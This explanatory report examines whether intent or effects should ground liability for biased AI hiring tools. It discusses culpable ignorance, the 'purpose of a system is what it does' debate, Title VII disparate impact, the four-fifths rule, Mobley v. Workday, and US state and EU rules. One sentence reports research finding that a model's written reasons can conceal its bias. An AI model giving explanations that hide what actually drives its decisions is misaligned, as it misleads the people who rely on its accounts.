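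A year later, researchers report that several similar tools penalise career breaks. The firm's head of product reads a summary but doesn't order a test, because no customer has complained. The harm is now foreseeable, and her decision is a benighting act in Smith's sense. Good faith may still excuse a junior engineer who never saw the warnings and whose job did not include looking for them. It does little to excuse the head of product, unless Rosen is right that she is to blame only if she knew she ought to test. Researchers have warned about biased hiring tools for years, so any firm that starts building a hiring tool today can already foresee the harm.

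If a company's analyst audits the tool and finds that it passes 40% of qualified men and 28% of equally qualified women, anyone who reads and understands her report can no longer plead ignorance. A manager might read it and fail to see what it means. *Negligence and Culpable Ignorance* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, distinguishes this from an earlier failure to investigate, and argues that someone who overlooks evidence she already has is at least partly to blame.

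Good faith still matters here, because the firm needs time to check the figures, warn its customers and build a repair. It needn't always switch the tool off at once, since customers would go back to human recruiters, who could be worse, as Amsterdam's caseworkers may have been. But the firm would have to find out whether the recruiters are worse.

The engineers report that making the tool ignore employment gaps would raise the pass rate for women to 38%, but would cost $60,000 and make the tool slightly less accurate. The managers leave the tool in place and put off the change for a year because sales are good. If 1,000 qualified women apply each month, the delay keeps 1,200 of them from going forward over the year, and the firm saves $50 for each of those women.

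The managers may sincerely wish these women well, and they don't intend to exclude them. The doctrine of double effect still doesn't excuse them, because a less harmful alternative was available and waiting brought little benefit. Their good faith is a defence only against the charge that they set out to hurt women. They may still be guilty of what Garcia calls disregard, if they would have paid for the repair had men been losing out.

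The firm could also obscure its own role. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that developers could use automatic explanations to shift blame onto the program or the people it judges. If a woman's rejection is explained by "gaps in employment", the explanation is accurate, but it presents her career break as the problem instead of the firm's decision to keep penalising it.

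### Does a known effect become a purpose?

Critics of such a firm might say that excluding women has become the tool's purpose. They could quote the British management consultant Stafford Beer, who held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. He used the maxim in a 1979 book and again in a 2001 address, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). In the address, he said it was a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention".

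Some of his examples were deliberately absurd. He lived forty miles from a mainline station and could reach it only on a small, noisy train, so he concluded that the railway's purpose was to discourage him from travelling. He accepted that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to a system. Someone who lived beside the station might have attributed a different one.

Some people use the maxim as advice to study what a system does, whatever its stated purpose, as an auditor does when comparing pass rates. Others use it to infer what the people in charge want. The technology writer Anil Dash comes close to this in *Systems* (2024), where he recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do".

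In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that the maxim is obviously false. A cancer hospital may cure two thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but nobody runs them for that reason. He complained that people use the maxim to pick out a system's worst effect and accuse somebody of wanting it.

In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander answered readers' comments on the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does." One reader argued that anyone who keeps a system going after learning its results has tacitly accepted them as its purpose. The reader quoted a joke about a man who gets another shelter cat whenever coyotes eat one of his, and so is really feeding shelter cats to coyotes. Alexander agreed that this would be a good answer to people who say a system needn't change because the intentions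 behind it are good, but he doubted that many people say so. Perhaps few say it openly, but a manager who skips an audit because she trusts her team's motives is acting on the same idea.

Another reader, Aashish Reddy, replied in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. Alexander treats "purpose" and "goal" as synonyms, but Reddy attributes goals to people and purposes to systems. For Reddy, the maxim applies when a different structure would produce different results, but not when the task is simply hard. Reorganising a hospital won't cure every cancer, but a civil service that rewards caution could reward speed instead. By this test, the gap in the hiring tool is part of its purpose, since spending $60,000 would have closed most of it.

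Drawing on double effect, the writer Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed asking whether the people running a system would gladly switch to a version that did the same good without the harm. Alexander found this test useful but pointed out that those people may disagree with each other. For example, a charity's donors might be glad to stop paying its chief executive a high salary, but the chief executive would not be.

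The managers of the hiring tool would probably accept a free repair. If a routine update closed the gap, they wouldn't pay to bring it back, whereas the employer who wanted to save on parental leave might. The managers are to blame for choosing to accept the gap to save $50 a woman, but it wasn't their purpose in the ordinary sense of the word. Critics who say the firm wanted the gap have much more to prove, though the difference can matter in American courts, which sometimes ask whether someone acted "because of" an effect.

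### What intentions still tell us

Intentions help to predict what people will do next. Alexander gives the example of Iran's intelligence service, which keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration. Anyone who knows the service is trying to stop infiltration can predict that it will question staff and intercept messages. Suppose a regulator orders two firms to stop penalising employment gaps. A firm that had overlooked the problem will probably comply, but one that wanted to exclude women may look for a substitute, such as a history of part-time work. The regulator should therefore check the second firm more often.

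Intentions also matter when we judge character. Some philosophers, including Scanlon, argue that a bad intention doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but can show what is wrong with the person's reasoning. For example, an employer might buy a hiring tool hoping it will keep women out, only to find that it treats them fairly. Applicants who learn of his intention have reason to distrust him even though the tool hasn't harmed them.

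People blame developers even without proof of malice. In three studies with 1,153 participants, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that blame for an AI system's developers depended mainly on how unfair its decision seemed, while blame for its users depended more on how harmful the decision was. These results don't show that people assign blame correctly.

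Punishment should depend partly on intentions, because deliberately excluding women is worse than carelessly failing to notice that a tool excludes them. It should also depend on what a firm does once it learns that its tool is causing harm. If a regulator fines firms that report unequal outcomes as heavily as firms that hide them, managers will have a reason not to audit their tools.

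## Does the law look at motives or at effects?

American courts consider motives in some discrimination cases and effects in others, depending on the defendant and the law involved. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and the victim must prove that this was intentional. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group without adequate justification, whatever the purpose. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids both. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, forbids only intentional discrimination.

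### Good intent at a power station

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company's power station in Draper, North Carolina, had employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company ended this policy in 1965, when Title VII took effect, but then required new recruits to the better departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had started before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without diplomas.

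The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who returned to finish school. The justices accepted this but ruled unanimously against the company because nobody had shown that the diploma or the tests measured ability to do the jobs. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" such procedures. Black workers had fewer diplomas partly because the state had given them inferior, segregated schools, so the diploma rule extended the effects of that discrimination to jobs at the power station. Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

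### Purpose under the Constitution

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police challenged a verbal skills test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. They relied on the Constitution because Title VII didn't cover government employers when the case began. The Court ruled that an official practice isn't unconstitutional solely because it burdens one race more than another. An unequal effect can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose, but plaintiffs must still prove the purpose. The justices feared that an effects test would endanger a wide range of tax, welfare and licensing laws, since many of these burden poor people more, and therefore Black people.

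*Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) made purpose harder to prove. Massachusetts ranked every qualified veteran above every other candidate for most civil-service jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men, partly because the armed forces had long restricted how many women could serve. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators must have known that the rule would shut women out, but the Court held that this knowledge was not enough. Feeney had to show that they had acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

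That distinction resembles the one between intended and foreseen harm in the doctrine of double effect, but the law is more lenient about foreseen harm. Under *Feeney*, a legislature that foresees harm from a facially neutral rule generally needs only a rational reason for the rule.

The Supreme Court will soon consider the reverse situation, in which officials may have had a discriminatory purpose but the group they allegedly targeted still does well. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say the county designed a race-neutral admissions policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils at four selective schools. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented at the schools compared with their share of applicants. In October 2026 the Court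 agreed to decide whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

Whether a policy disadvantages a group depends partly on the comparison. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of places from 45% to 35%. The group is still overrepresented, but it has lost ten percentage points. Garcia, who judges actions by the attitudes behind them, could object to the policy without choosing between these comparisons. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the ruling could also affect employment law.

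### How a disparate-impact claim works

In a claim about effects under Title VII, the burden of proof passes back and forth. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, outlines the steps:

1. The applicant shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. If she can't separate the parts of a decision process, Title VII lets her challenge the process as a whole, which could help when a model is opaque.
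2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that staff must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, so it is legal only if the work requires it.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

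An employer using the hypothetical tool that marked down career breaks could argue that he needs staff who stay and that the tool predicts who will. A rejected woman could answer that repairing the tool would close most of the gap between men and women. An employer who knew about the repair and refused it would be in a weak position, although he could reply that the repaired tool is slightly less accurate and so doesn't serve him equally well.

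If a plaintiff wins a Title VII case on effects alone, the court can order the employer to change the practice and award her back pay. She can get punitive damages or compensation for distress only if she proves the discrimination was intentional.

### What the four-fifths rule measures

In their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below four fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

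Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the pass rates is 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The tool would have had to pass 48 applicants from group B to reach it.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If applicants in both groups had an even chance of passing, a gap of 20 or more would occur less than one time in a hundred. If each group had only ten applicants, and six passed in one and four in the other, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

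The ratio can also miss a real gap. If a tool passes 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from group A and 5,700 of 10,000 from group B, the ratio is 0.95. Chance would almost never produce that difference, and 300 more people in group B would have passed at group A's rate. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance and don't treat 0.8 as a safe harbour.

A ratio of 0.67 is a reason to investigate, which is the modest role that unequal outcomes have under Loury's presumption. It doesn't establish that anyone intended to exclude group B or that the tool is illegal. It also doesn't show which part of the tool produced the gap, whether the applicants were equally qualified, or whether the tool predicts good work.

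### The federal retreat from effects

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, then told its staff to close complaints that relied only on effects.

Title VI forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals, schools and city governments. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI rules that prohibited unintentional discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people can't sue under Title VI over effects alone, so only the agencies could enforce those rules. The repeal therefore matters more than a similar change to job discrimination rules would.

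The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 by rescinding its version, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The next month, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* says the agency argued that these cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

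On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional and told the agency so. In a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the office says unequal effects should serve only to "smoke out intentional discrimination". On this view, an employer should be liable only if the figures strongly suggest a hidden discriminatory motive.

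The opinion would change every step of a claim. According to Knappenberger, applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. Employers would need to show only that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office says aptitude tests are "presumptively job-related", so Duke Power's tests would initially have been presumed valid, though the company's history of open segregation might have overcome that presumption.

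The DOJ's opinion doesn't bind courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove an official benchmark, the four-fifths rule, but wouldn't repeal Title VII, so as of December 2026 a rejected applicant can still sue a private employer over the unequal effects of its hiring practices.

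### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring shows how much it matters whether courts test for motive or effect. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

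Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Mobley could pursue his claims about effects but not those about intention (Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). At that early stage she had to assume that his factual claims were true. The number and timing of his rejections, together with his claim that Workday trained its tools on biased data, made it plausible that the software was screening him out because of a protected trait. Mobley also argued that Workday knew about the discriminatory effects, but Lin replied that knowing about a harmful effect isn't the same as intending it. He could ask to restore the claims about intention if evidence of it emerged.

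Workday argued that Title VII didn't cover it because it only sells software. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the EEOC disagreed, saying that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer gives it enough authority over hiring. The judge accepted that theory for the purposes of the early ruling. Without it, an employer could hand its screening to a vendor the law didn't cover.

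In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that the company tests it rigorously. Even if true, this reply doesn't settle a claim about effects, because a qualification can exclude one group more than another.

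More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider groups based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the disputed features ever scored them.
- Employers choose and configure the features, and their own recruiters decide whom to reject.
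- Applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.
- The data contains no ages, and the applicants' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

The comparison between employers would be important evidence if it were reliable, but the account comes from Workday, and the applicants' descriptions of rejection or silence are a crude measure. A proper comparison would need pass rates for similar jobs with and without the feature. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

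### State and city rules

Several states are extending effect-based liability to AI while the federal government retreats from it. In October 2025, California began applying its existing ban on discrimination, including practices with unjustified discriminatory effects, to automated hiring systems. The rules also require employers to keep relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether a company tested for bias and how it responded to the results, so careful testing can count in its favor. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require businesses to tell people about automated tools used for major decisions.

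Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Its definition covered unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment. After objections from industry, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then moved to replace the law with narrower rules on notice and explanation that would start in 2027. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws,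 arguing that Colorado's might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects.

New York City relies on disclosure instead. Employers that use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and publish the ratios between groups' selection rates, but the city does not require a minimum ratio. It can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city for weak enforcement.

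### Europe's test of justification

European Union law prohibits "indirect discrimination", which means using an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The victim doesn't have to prove intention. The rule is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law covers race discrimination in jobs, housing, goods and services, but discrimination by age, disability or religion mainly at work.

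The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied these ideas to a physical technology in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could hardly read them. Other customers' meters were no higher than 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The judges left the decision to a Bulgarian court, but said the practice might be unlawful even without a link to prejudice, if less harmful measures could prevent tampering or the burden on residents was disproportionate.

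An opaque system can also count against the employer who uses it. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), Danish workers couldn't tell how their employer had calculated their pay, but the women earned less on average. The Court of Justice held that the employer then had to prove that the pay system didn't discriminate. Under a similar rule for AI, applicants wouldn't have to explain a model they can't inspect.

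The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. It classes many systems for hiring, education, credit and welfare as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

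The AI Act regulates how companies build and use these systems but doesn't require equal pass rates. A developer could follow every procedure and still sell a tool that puts women at an unjustified disadvantage. The employer using it could then lose an indirect-discrimination case. Victims don't have to wait until 2027 to bring one.

### Should companies be liable for effects?

Supporters of effect-based liability can argue that motives are hard to prove when a model makes the decision. A neural network contains no statement of intent to score women lower, and a model's written reasons can hide its bias, as Karvonen and Marks found. But a company that holds the right records can calculate each group's pass rate in minutes. It can also rerun old applications through another version of its tool to see whether the gap shrinks, which would be much harder to do with a human recruiter's decisions.

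Liability for effects also gives companies a reason to check for unequal results. If only intention counts, a manager who never compares men's and women's results faces less legal risk than one who compares them and then hesitates to fix a gap. Negligence claims protect workers less than they might seem to, because Title VII imposes no general duty of care.

However, the effects are not always easy for outsiders to measure. Mobley's lawyers have spent more than three years on their case and, by Workday's account, still have no data on applicants' ages. Effect-based liability therefore depends on record-keeping rules like California's and on judges willing to order companies to hand over the records.

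Critics say this liability pushes companies towards quotas, and the Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The worry is reasonable, because the company whose tool passed 60 people from group A and 40 from group B could reach four fifths by passing eight more from group B, whatever their qualifications. Doing that because of their race would be disparate treatment, and the 1991 law bans adjusting test scores by race.

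The Supreme Court dealt with this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the vacancies and the city feared a lawsuit over the exam's unequal effects. The Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, most of whom were white, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

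Effect-based liability doesn't require quotas, though. Suppose a second version of the tool predicts performance equally well and passes 56 people from group A and 50 from group B, for a ratio of 0.89. The company can adopt that version and apply it identically to everyone. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before using a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Developers are in a better position than New Haven was, since they can compare versions before any applicant has a result that could be taken away. They still have to choose what to equalise when fairness measures conflict, and a ratio of pass rates doesn't measure errors.

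A second objection is that the law holds companies liable for disparities they didn't cause. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B hold a forklift licence, a warehouse that requires one will have a selection-rate ratio of 0.67, even though it had no part in who got trained. Title VII gives the warehouse a defence, because drivers need the licence. It would lose only if it required the licence for work that doesn't involve a forklift, and then its own rule would be keeping people out.

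The defence can still be expensive. A large employer can pay experts to show that its test predicts good work, but a business like the small cleaning company in Posner's case may find it cheaper to settle or hire by quota. Courts can reduce that pressure by making applicants identify the practice that caused the gap, as the Supreme Court required of plaintiffs in 2015 when it allowed effect-based claims about housing. But if courts accept any practice an employer finds convenient, as the Office of Legal Counsel wants, a useless diploma rule like the one in *Griggs* could survive.
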